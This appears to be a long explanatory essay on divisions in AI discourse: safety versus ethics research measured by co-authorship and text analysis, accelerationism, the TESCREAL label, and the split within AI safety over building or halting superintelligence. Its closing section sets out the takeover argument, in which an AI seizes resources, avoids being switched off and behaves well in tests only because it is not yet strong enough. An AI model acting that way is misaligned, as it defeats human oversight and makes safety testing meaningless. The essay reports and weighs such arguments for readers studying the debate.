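The groups agree more on policy. Members of both think that technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities, that competition encourages harm, and that design flaws will be harder to correct later. They support many of the same regulations.

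Bristow and colleagues list questions that the two stereotypes handle badly: whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether anyone can measure intelligence as a quantity, whether recent generative AI was a real leap in ability, whether companies benefit from talk of extinction, and how much control individuals should have over AI systems. The stereotypes also don't match political identity, since people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) traces the arguments among responsible-AI researchers to another division, between functionalist and constructivist views of knowledge. Functionalist tests treat a model as an isolated predictor, while constructivists hold that people build knowledge together in a social setting.

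The essay describes the grievances more persuasively than it shows that the camps are unreal. Bristow and colleagues draw heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every complaint. The interviews with signatories are better evidence that views cut across the divide, because they record people who hold unexpected combinations of opinions.

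### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures the divide by co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one term from their lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers not mainly about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

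Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. They then left out anyone with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 authors who had written together.

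Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1 percent. Roytburg and Miller, who call the result a "schism", take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between authors who both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics.

Their own table of authors does not fit that interpretation. Only 27 percent of the 4,564 authors are pure safety and 22 percent are pure ethics, while the other 51 percent are mixed. Under this scoring, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have co-written a paper, because it would have to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords at once. Homophily in a network of pure authors would therefore be 100 percent by definition, and every link between the fields must involve at least one mixed author.

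Roytburg and Miller appear to have assigned every mixed author to either safety or ethics, presumably according to which kind of keyword was more common in that author's work. They also report that 73.5 percent of links involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and 68.2 percent of links involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. For all three percentages to hold in a network with two groups, about 47 of every 100 links must join two safety authors, 36 must join two ethics authors, and 17 must cross between the fields. These add up to 100, which leaves no links for a third group. The percentages for their separate network of papers fit together in the same way.

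Suppose a researcher has written nine papers about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, and a tenth that also matches the keyword "racial bias". This person is mixed in the table of authors but apparently a safety researcher in the network, where every paper they wrote with another safety researcher counts as evidence of separation. The 51 percent is also not a count of people who bridge the fields, because a single keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

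If researchers chose collaborators without regard to field, about 51 percent of links would still join people on the same side, given how the links are divided between the two sides. The observed share, 83 percent, is much higher, but part of the difference comes from the method. Authors get their labels from their papers, so people who write together tend to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling labels among authors and by rewiring the links at random. Both checks break the connection between a paper and the labels of the people who wrote it, so neither can measure how much of the homophily that connection creates. A better check would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

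The claim about bridges is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The results section instead gives a figure for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The table compares this and two related results with what they found after shuffling the labels.

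| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the fields that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains between the fields that run through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Removing the 100 best-connected authors would damage links between the fields, but it would damage links between two randomly chosen groups nearly as much. A few prolific authors hold the whole network together, so the fields' dependence on them mostly reflects how these researchers collaborate in general.

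The distances in the last row are better evidence of separation, because safety and ethics researchers are somewhat harder to connect than chance would predict. Even so, ethics researchers are not a tight group, since only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, compared with 16.9 percent of cross-field pairs and 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers. By seven steps, the difference between within-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

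"Schism" is therefore too strong a word for these findings. Researchers seem to write more often with people who study similar topics, but that is probably true in most of computer science, and Roytburg and Miller do not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of fields. They combine six years of papers in one network, so their percentages cannot show whether the two groups are writing together less over time. Co-authorship also does not measure hostility. Two people may never write together because they dislike each other's ideas, or because one studies hiring software and the other studies how robots explore.

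### How often papers discuss the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. It distinguishes four ways researchers can respond to tensions between the fields.

Safety and ethics researchers can approach each other's field in four ways. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit it. An ethics researcher might argue, for example, that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. In disengagement, they refuse to discuss the substance of the disagreement. In compartmentalized coexistence, they pursue separate agendas and acknowledge the other field only rhetorically, as when a conference runs parallel sessions with no exchange between them. In critical bridging, they identify where the fields disagree and look for problems to work on together.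 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor bridging but see uses for all four. For example, confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, and disengagement lets people get on with their work.

To count these responses, they had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Scores of 1 and 2 count as low. The table omits 19 papers whose full text Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could not find.

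| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the total, but the scale cannot show how much of it is deliberate. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, whatever the reason. That describes 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers, or about seven in ten of all those classed as disengaged. The other field may be irrelevant to a safety paper about how a neural network stores facts or an ethics paper about working conditions for data labelers.

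The other disengaged papers name or cite the other field, but only in passing or without combining its concerns with their own. Many would fit the prose definition of coexistence, which also involves a merely rhetorical acknowledgment. They do not count as coexistence because the scoring is stricter than the definition. A paper must explicitly argue that the two fields' concerns are connected to reach an integration score of 3.

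The largest group would be more accurately labelled "papers on other subjects". The 95.4 percent figure shows that very little of the research literature discusses the divide, but not that researchers avoid the subject on purpose. To show that, one would have to ask them, or at least compare these papers with a baseline, such as how often papers on fairness discuss privacy.

Of more than 3,500 safety and ethics papers, only 32 confront the other field, and 26 of those are ethics papers. An ethics paper was more than four times as likely as a safety paper to be confrontational. Ethics researchers were also the critics in the 2023 dispute, when they attacked a letter from a safety organization. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, though mostly without discussing it in depth.

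These counts depend on how reliably the language model scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had called disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own judgment when convinced. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures are not an independent test of the model. The sample also included only about 3 percent of the disengaged papers, so the check was much better at finding papers wrongly placed in a rare mode than at finding bridging papers wrongly called disengaged. The rare modes could be somewhat more common than the table shows, although probably not by enough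 to change the overall pattern.

### What counts as a safety paper

The two studies also use different sources. Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings. They excluded preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, because these may not represent a field well and because many later appear at conferences. They also thought it impractical to search for every relevant preprint without distorting the network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers because they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, and because researchers in that field often release new work as preprints and blog posts. Neither study includes discussions on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

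These choices probably affect the results in different directions. Roytburg and Miller could be understating the social distance, because conference proceedings omit safety researchers who rarely publish in academic venues, and those researchers may have few ethics collaborators. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample may exaggerate the separation. They drew their ethics papers from two specialist conferences, FAccT and AIES, and their safety papers partly from prominent safety laboratories, which leaves out much of the work that falls between the two fields, including fairness papers at general machine learning conferences. They also set aside the newer label "sociotechnical AI safety", even though they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields.

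The labels raise a similar problem, since Roytburg and Miller count "explainability" as a safety keyword but "transparency" as an ethics keyword. They tested their keyword lists on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand. The keywords found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but the false-match rates were 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. Adding the language model helped, and two human judges each agreed with more than 90 percent of its decisions in a sample of 120. But the model was only used to filter papers, and the score that classifies each paper as safety, ethics or mixed still comes from the keywords.

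Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified ethics papers by where they appeared, which works badly for some interesting cases. For example, the pause letter's first footnote cites a paper on how current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. The paper looks like safety research, but this method would label it ethics because it appeared at the 2022 AIES conference.

The largest count comes from *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro. They analyzed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and had a language model assign each to exactly one class, so no paper could count as both safety and ethics. By their definitions, safety research rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. The definitions explain part of this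 gap, since Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Those definitions alone would not rule out discussion of race, but only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention it, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The same paper can be classified differently depending on the method. Suppose researchers publish a paper at FAccT on how to explain a bank's automated loan decisions to rejected applicants, with "explainability" as its only keyword. Roytburg and Miller would count it as pure safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count it as ethics because of the conference. Silva and Oduro would probably put it in a separate class for reliability and explanation, which belongs to neither field. Each label is defensible, and each would change the size of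 the gap a little.

### Topics that both fields study

Despite these differences, the co-authorship and text analyses found some of the same topics shared by safety and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. They also compare accountability, a concern of ethics, with scalable oversight, the safety problem of supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided. They based these comparisons on their reading of the literature, not on measurements.

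Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tested for overlap by hand. One of them read the titles and abstracts of the papers in both collections and labeled them with a combined list of risks and remedies. Opaque models again appear prominently in both fields, as do flawed benchmarks, weak governance, missing information about training data, models that perform worse when conditions change, and malicious use. The fields also share methods for learning what people value and building those values into AI systems.

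Safety and ethics researchers sometimes ask different questions about the same topic. Ethics researchers often ask whether a rejected applicant can understand and challenge a decision, while safety researchers study the model's internals to monitor or control its behavior. When the data change, safety researchers worry that a system will fail, and ethics researchers worry that it will become unfair. Ethics researchers do almost all the work on facial recognition and on how people can appeal automated decisions, while safety researchers do most of the work on self-improving systems and on malicious tampering by outsiders with a system's reward signals.

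The few papers that engage with the other field tend to do so over values. About 31 percent of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper discusses whose preferences should be used in a safety technique such as training a model on human preferences. Confrontational papers often argue that no single target can represent values on which people disagree. None of the bridging papers address technical work on making models robust, although about a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

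That absence has practical consequences, because a safeguard designed to prevent one kind of harm can cause another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalized groups. They recommend systematic studies of how such safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area. This is evidence against a split into two separate camps, although the areas were broad and the conference that supplied most of the participants aims to bring the fields together. Interviewees said their goals were aligned but their methods differed. Getting access to people and knowledge was a bigger problem for them. One philosopher found it hard to meet experts in human-centered AI, and a governance researcher said that safety groups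 still dominated the joint conference because they "have money and presence".

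## Accelerationists, doomers and the TESCREAL label

Press guides usually place accelerationists and doomers at opposite ends of the AI debate. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the two belong to one family, which they named TESCREAL after seven movements. The two camps do share a history, and some of the best-known people in both still imagine a similar future. But the camps make opposite demands of governments, so the label is a poor guide to anyone's views on AI policy.

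### The Extropians

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Their first organized movement, the Extropians, formed in the early 1990s and combined this goal with a strong belief in free markets. The Extropians also proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. Under their "proactionary principle", anyone deciding whether to create a technology must also consider the harm of going without it.

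Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager in about 1995, according to Justen. Other members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. They looked forward to the singularity, when self-improving machines would transform the world faster than humans could follow. In 1998, Yudkowsky called "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the "Interim Meaning of Life", because he expected the singularity to end human suffering.

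Yudkowsky founded a nonprofit in 2000 to bring that day closer. But by 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. He now wants governments to shut down AI development. He could reach that position without giving up the Extropians' hopes, just by changing his estimate of what a superintelligent machine would do.

### The accelerationists' case

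Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI company Extropic, started effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In July 2022, he and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, explained the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, quotes early reactions to the movement, including Gebru's comment that its members were "absolutely bonkers".

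The *Notes* begin with a theory by the physicist Jeremy England, which holds that matter can rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and release it in a less usable form. Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe favors whatever does this best. In their account, life does it well because it copies itself, and intelligence helps life find more energy. They describe companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful organisms. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilization grow. Verdon measures growth on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy.

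Jezos and bayeslord also use a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They conclude that a society adapts faster when many different experiments compete, and that heavy regulation slows adaptation by making the experiments more alike. They add that regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic world and that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt.

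The physics does not support the conclusion. The *Notes* cite a theorem that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. The ratio is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy (roughly, disorder) that the process produces and k is a constant. The theorem explains why smoke never turns back into a log, but it does not rank two different futures, such as one with AI regulation and one without. Even if the universe did favor growth, it would not follow that people should. To illustrate this, one reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will feed younger living things.

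Fisher's theorem has a similar gap, because it does not cover the case doomers fear, an experiment whose failure would kill everyone. Variation helps a population adapt as long as the population survives its failures.

Accelerationists can argue for speed without appealing to thermodynamics, as Marc Andreessen did in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He called markets and innovation a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever, according to Fortune (2023), and wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". He described deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people. 404 Media quotes the list, which includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as names for one campaign against technology. This groups safety researchers with ethics researchers, although the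 two camps spent much of 2023 attacking each other.

The argument about lives depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year. A ten-year delay would then mean ten million more deaths, or one for every 800 people alive today. If the delay also reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800, it would save more lives on average than it lost, even without counting future generations. Verdon puts the probability of catastrophe at "zero or near zero", so he sees only the harm in delay. Yudkowsky could accept the same arithmetic and conclude that delay would save lives.

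Accelerationists also fear regulatory capture, in which established companies such as Anthropic use safety rules to burden start-ups and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could share this fear, expecting a licensing law to protect the largest companies without making their products safer.

### Varieties of accelerationism

People who want faster AI development disagree about why, and some want to speed up only part of it. Verdon's version is a cosmic philosophy, but its libertarian politics can appeal to people independently. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, the futurist Giulio Prisco calls himself "a radical libertarian at heart" and welcomes e/acc partly for its politics. The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc mainly as a cultural movement whose founder, he says, wanted to counter the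 "degrowth and doomer movements" that spread distrust of technology.

Some accelerationists support open models because they want powerful systems to keep one another in check. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres summarizes the idea as a thousand good AGIs restraining a dangerous one, and compares it to the gun lobby's claim that good people with guns stop bad people with guns. The plan works only if defense is about as easy as attack, or easier. If one system could design a virus faster than a thousand others could produce a vaccine, having more systems would not help much.

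Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a different program, "d/acc", in his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralized or differential. Buterin agrees with accelerationists that most technologies have left people better off and that delay can do great harm. But he thinks AGI is unusually likely to be an exception, so he wants to speed up the technologies that protect people. Unchained reports his complaint that both sides have "far too many plans to save the world" that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". That objection applies to a government licensing office as well as to a single dominant AI company.

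Other accelerationists would welcome AI successors to humanity. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life, and say that some in the movement, including Jezos, consider themselves "post-humanists". The *Notes* compare people who fear such successors to ancestral species fearing their own descendants. They also dismiss the risk that machines without consciousness will take over, predicting that conscious ones will be fitter. This is speculation, and if it is wrong, unconscious machines could replace humans, which Bostrom has described as a kind of existential catastrophe.

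The Tech Right consists largely of technology investors allied with the Trump administration. David Sacks's podcast, "All-In", for example, co-hosted the launch of the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The group argues for fast development and light regulation by appealing to American interests more than to the galaxy's long-term future, and its members don't need a view on machine consciousness to hold this position.

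The name "e/acc", which Justen thinks peaked in 2024, has not lasted as well as the politics. When Andreessen's firm reposted a 2023 interview about the manifesto on January 1, 2026, it kept the title *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Critics still use "e/acc". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that accelerationist ideology is influencing AI development now, and that e/acc's faith in markets is more worrying than its faith in technology. AFP's 2026 guide uses "accelerationist" without the "effective". In 2026 the name seems more useful to observers than to members, though nobody appears to have counted the people who still call themselves e/acc.

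### The seven movements and the eugenics argument

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They wanted to know which ideologies were driving the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reports on money and organizations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

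Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to shorten sentences. Describing Bostrom, for example, meant saying that he was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

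| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | Pursue transhumanism through free markets and expansion into space |
| Singularitarianism | Prepare for a self-improving AI that far surpasses humans |
| Cosmism (modern) | Spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Learn to reason clearly and make better decisions |
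| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Give great moral weight to effects on the far future |

The argument starts with Francis Galton and the eugenicists who followed him, who wanted people with traits they considered desirable to have more children, and others to have fewer or none. Some 20th-century eugenicists then asked why they should stop at improving humanity when they might create something superior to it. This idea became transhumanism. The word dates from 1957 and the modern movement from the late 1980s, according to Globaia's simplified guide to the paper. By then, genetic engineering had made it conceivable to change human traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics.

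Gebru and Torres then connect transhumanism to the other six movements through four common features. The movements share ancestors and many of their current members. They expect either a utopia or an apocalypse, and AGI could bring about either. Their members show some of the same discriminatory attitudes as the early eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. The movements also have rich supporters. Gebru and Torres name Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Andreessen, Buterin and others, and argue that their money helped make AGI a central goal of the industry.

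Gebru and Torres also object to that goal on engineering grounds. They consider it inherently unsafe to try to build a machine that people might use for anything, because nobody can design adequate tests for it. They also argue that the work consumes enormous resources, often at the expense of people who are already marginalized, and that companies present themselves as safety organizations while avoiding responsibility for harm they have already caused. They recommend building systems with a well-defined purpose. This part of their argument does not depend on whether transhumanism has influenced the AI industry.

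Torres calls the conflict between accelerationists and doomers a "family dispute". Torres would put accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot-wide map of ideologies, with AI ethics three feet away. Accelerationists and effective altruists both worry about stagnation and want civilization to grow as large as possible, spread through space and preserve consciousness, though Verdon wants to maximize energy use and longtermists want to maximize moral value. In Torres's account, the main difference is how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone.

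That map places people by their visions of the far future. On a map of policy demands, Verdon and Yudkowsky would be at opposite edges, and the press guides would look accurate. Torres is right that the visions are similar, but legislators mostly have to choose between the policies.

### Replies from critics

Some replies accuse Gebru and Torres of arguing from guilt by association. *Robots are Racist*, a hostile article in Pirate Wires, reduces Gebru's argument to the claim that people who want to build AGI "are basically Nazis". Gebru and Torres did not write that, but the article does point to a real weakness in their argument, since an idea's origins do not determine what it means to people who hold it now. Galton also pioneered statistical correlation, which researchers use to find racial bias in algorithms.

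Gebru and Torres argue from ancestry, but they also claim that the old attitudes persist. Torres, a former longtermist, has cataloged examples and said that once you look for them, "they show up everywhere". The examples are evidence about the people quoted, but they do not show how common such attitudes are among effective altruists or AI safety researchers, or whether they are more common there than in other largely white and affluent professions. Finding that out would require surveying a representative sample.

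Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is the most useful reply because it accepts part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech. "Liberal democracy" would be a good name for what they share, but the peasant couldn't use it to work out how either party votes on taxes.

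Brennan's main objection is that Torres assumes everyone who takes part in a conversation believes its premises. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Someone may work to prevent engineered pandemics, give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets, and have no interest in creating trillions of digital people. Members have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for refusing to follow an argument to its strangest conclusion. Brennan doesn't say how many people stop at each point in the argument. Globaia's guide to the paper also acknowledges that many people associated with the movements don't hold all of these views, and describes the paper's claim as being about the ideologies behind the AGI race. That claim is easier to defend, but it makes the label less informative about any one person.

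Brennan also disputes that longtermism explains the priorities Torres dislikes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. A longtermist who considered climate change the greatest threat would want far more drastic action than governments take today, perhaps even a temporary ban on airplanes. Longtermists work on AI because they think it is more dangerous than climate change. So the dispute is partly about facts, like the one between safety and ethics researchers. Philosophy still matters because it affects how much a small chance of extinction should count against the certainty of harm to people alive today.

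*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) observes that longtermism can lead people either to criticize AI development because of existential risk or to support AGI as necessary for humanity's future. Yudkowsky held both positions at different times.

### The label in current use

Journalists adopted TESCREAL before the paper appeared. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, a column in Prospect used the term to explain the beliefs of both doomers and accelerationists. Before that, according to Truthdig, Andreessen had described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. He may have been joking, but it is a rare case of someone adopting a label that critics invented.

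More recently, *Whose Safety?* used the TESCREAL argument mainly against AI safety. Silva and Oduro write that the field neglects anti-Black racism because its intellectual roots go back to eugenics. As evidence of the field's priorities, they quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who considers digital intelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

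Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers shows how rarely safety research mentions race, but it cannot show that eugenics is the reason. A researcher may leave race out of a paper on loss of control because it seems irrelevant to the experiment, or because another field studies it. Silva and Oduro could test their explanation by comparing safety researchers who have ties to the seven movements with those who have none. If both groups mentioned race equally rarely, the movements would be an unlikely cause.

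Hinton is an awkward example for the same reason. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that he and Yoshua Bengio had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She suggested that Tegmark had persuaded Bengio and that Hinton had a connection through a former student at OpenAI. If people from outside the movements can come to fear AI this much, such fear doesn't reliably show that someone belongs to them.

### What the label predicts

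The table compares five people whose views on AI are well known. The second column is based on what Gebru and Torres have said about each of them.

| Person | In the bundle? | View of the danger | Policy demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | AGI built with current knowledge would wipe out humanity | Shut down AI development |
| Verdon | Yes, as a variant | Close to zero | No regulation that slows AI |
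| Buterin | Yes | AGI is unusually dangerous for a technology | Speed up defensive technology and spread power widely |
| Hinton | Not originally | AI could replace humans as the leading intelligence | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
| Torres | No, a former member | Continued technological progress will almost certainly bring catastrophe | Moratorium on AI research, perhaps permanent |

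Three people in the TESCREAL bundle want three different policies, while Torres, who thinks the bundle is dangerous, wants a policy close to Yudkowsky's. Brennan points out this similarity. Torres has criticized Yudkowsky for accepting the threat of military force, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without that threat. These famous examples show that membership in the bundle does not determine which policy a person supports, though they are not a representative sample.

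The TESCREAL label predicts attitudes toward other technologies better than attitudes toward AI. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, joked that "doomer" means an accelerationist who makes exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, calls himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything except" attempts to build human-level AI. Justen also finds that AI safety advocates usually like technology and enjoy riding in driverless cars, while much of the left-leaning opposition to AI dislikes the products themselves. If you knew only that someone belonged to the TESCREAL bundle, you could reasonably guess that they would support gene therapy or a mission to Mars, but not whether they wanted to ban superintelligence.

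## The dispute within AI safety over whether to build or halt

People choose the name "AI safety" for themselves, unlike TESCREAL, but it is no better a guide to which policies they support. Some people in AI safety want governments to prohibit superintelligence, and others work for the companies that may build it. In May 2023, people from both groups signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about whether to build advanced AI could all sign it.

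### Maps drawn by insiders

Søren Elverlin drew a map of the AI safety community as a landscape with towns and borders. Each town's size reflects how much Elverlin thought it contributed to AI safety, and its location reflects what its members focus on. OpenAI and DeepMind are both on the map. A laboratory and a critic who wants to close it could be neighbors if they studied similar problems.

Sam Bowman's 2022 guide to communities and ideologies has separate entries for AI safety, effective altruism, longtermism, rationalism, AI governance and "AGI optimism", the view that building an aligned AGI would be humanity's greatest achievement. Bowman reports that this view is fairly common within AI safety, that it influenced the creation of OpenAI and DeepMind, and that it caused tension among both companies' leaders. His list of the core community includes OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but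 he places Eliezer Yudkowsky in an earlier period, before deep learning. A year later, Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of shutting down AI development, argued for it in a widely read TIME article.

The map on AISafety.com, which dates from 2023 and has since been redesigned, lists organizations, programs and projects. It sorts them into 16 categories by what they do, such as funding, and has a graveyard for discontinued projects. It does not show which organizations want AI companies to stop.

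*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included that it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AGI companies and that it had advocated an unhelpful pause. Seven experts accepted, at least in part, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Another interviewee, Adam Gleave, considered it an open question whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent a takeover.

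The sample includes no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, because none of the members the interviewer approached were available. Many of the experts criticized MIRI, so the study records complaints about the institute without its replies.

### A map of arguments

In 2026, participants in a research program called AI Safety Camp mapped the arguments about catastrophe instead of the people who make them. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, start from the huge range of published estimates. Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction below 0.01 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99 percent. Their website divides the future into branches and asks users for a probability at each one. The first branch separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely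 (A) from all other worlds:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

P(E) is the overall chance of the catastrophe, and P(E | A) is its chance in worlds of type A. Further branches divide the cases by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the harm it is causing, and whether it expects that harm.

The website can then calculate how much each disagreement matters. In one example, two users differ over worlds where several AIs cause most of the danger. The first user puts the chance of catastrophe in those worlds at 10 percent, and the second puts it at 15 percent. Adopting the higher figure would raise the first user's overall estimate by only 2.2 percentage points, because that user thinks there is about a 44 percent chance of being in such a world. If the two users' overall estimates were 30 points apart,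 settling this question would close less than a tenth of the gap.

This is a useful way to compare forecasts, but the tree leaves out much of what divides people over building. Readers pointed out that it omits how difficult alignment is, whether governments will agree on a ban, and how careful the leading laboratory will be. The website also offers ready-made profiles of prominent figures, but Herrington and colleagues warn that these are AI-generated estimates inspired by public statements, which the figures have not endorsed.

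### The case for not building

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute thinks the 2023 statement concealed a split between two camps. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) describes one camp as wanting to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members consider superintelligence inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first. The other camp opposes the race. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the October 2025 superintelligence statement, and none did.

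Yudkowsky and Nate Soares summarize the case against building in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kaste reports the argument that the machine learning methods behind ChatGPT have made alignment harder, and that a superhuman AI might act quickly to wipe people out. Bowman's guide sets out the steps of the underlying argument, which many people on both sides accept.

An AI that plans better than any human could pursue almost any goal more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Even a harmless goal is dangerous if the system pursues it far enough. Bowman's example is a machine that calculates pi to ever more digits until it needs all the sun's energy. Knowing what people value would not make the machine care about it. It might also behave well in tests because it understood it was not yet strong enough to get its way. In that case,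 good test results would be weak evidence of safety, and people might be unable to stop the system by the time the problem became obvious.

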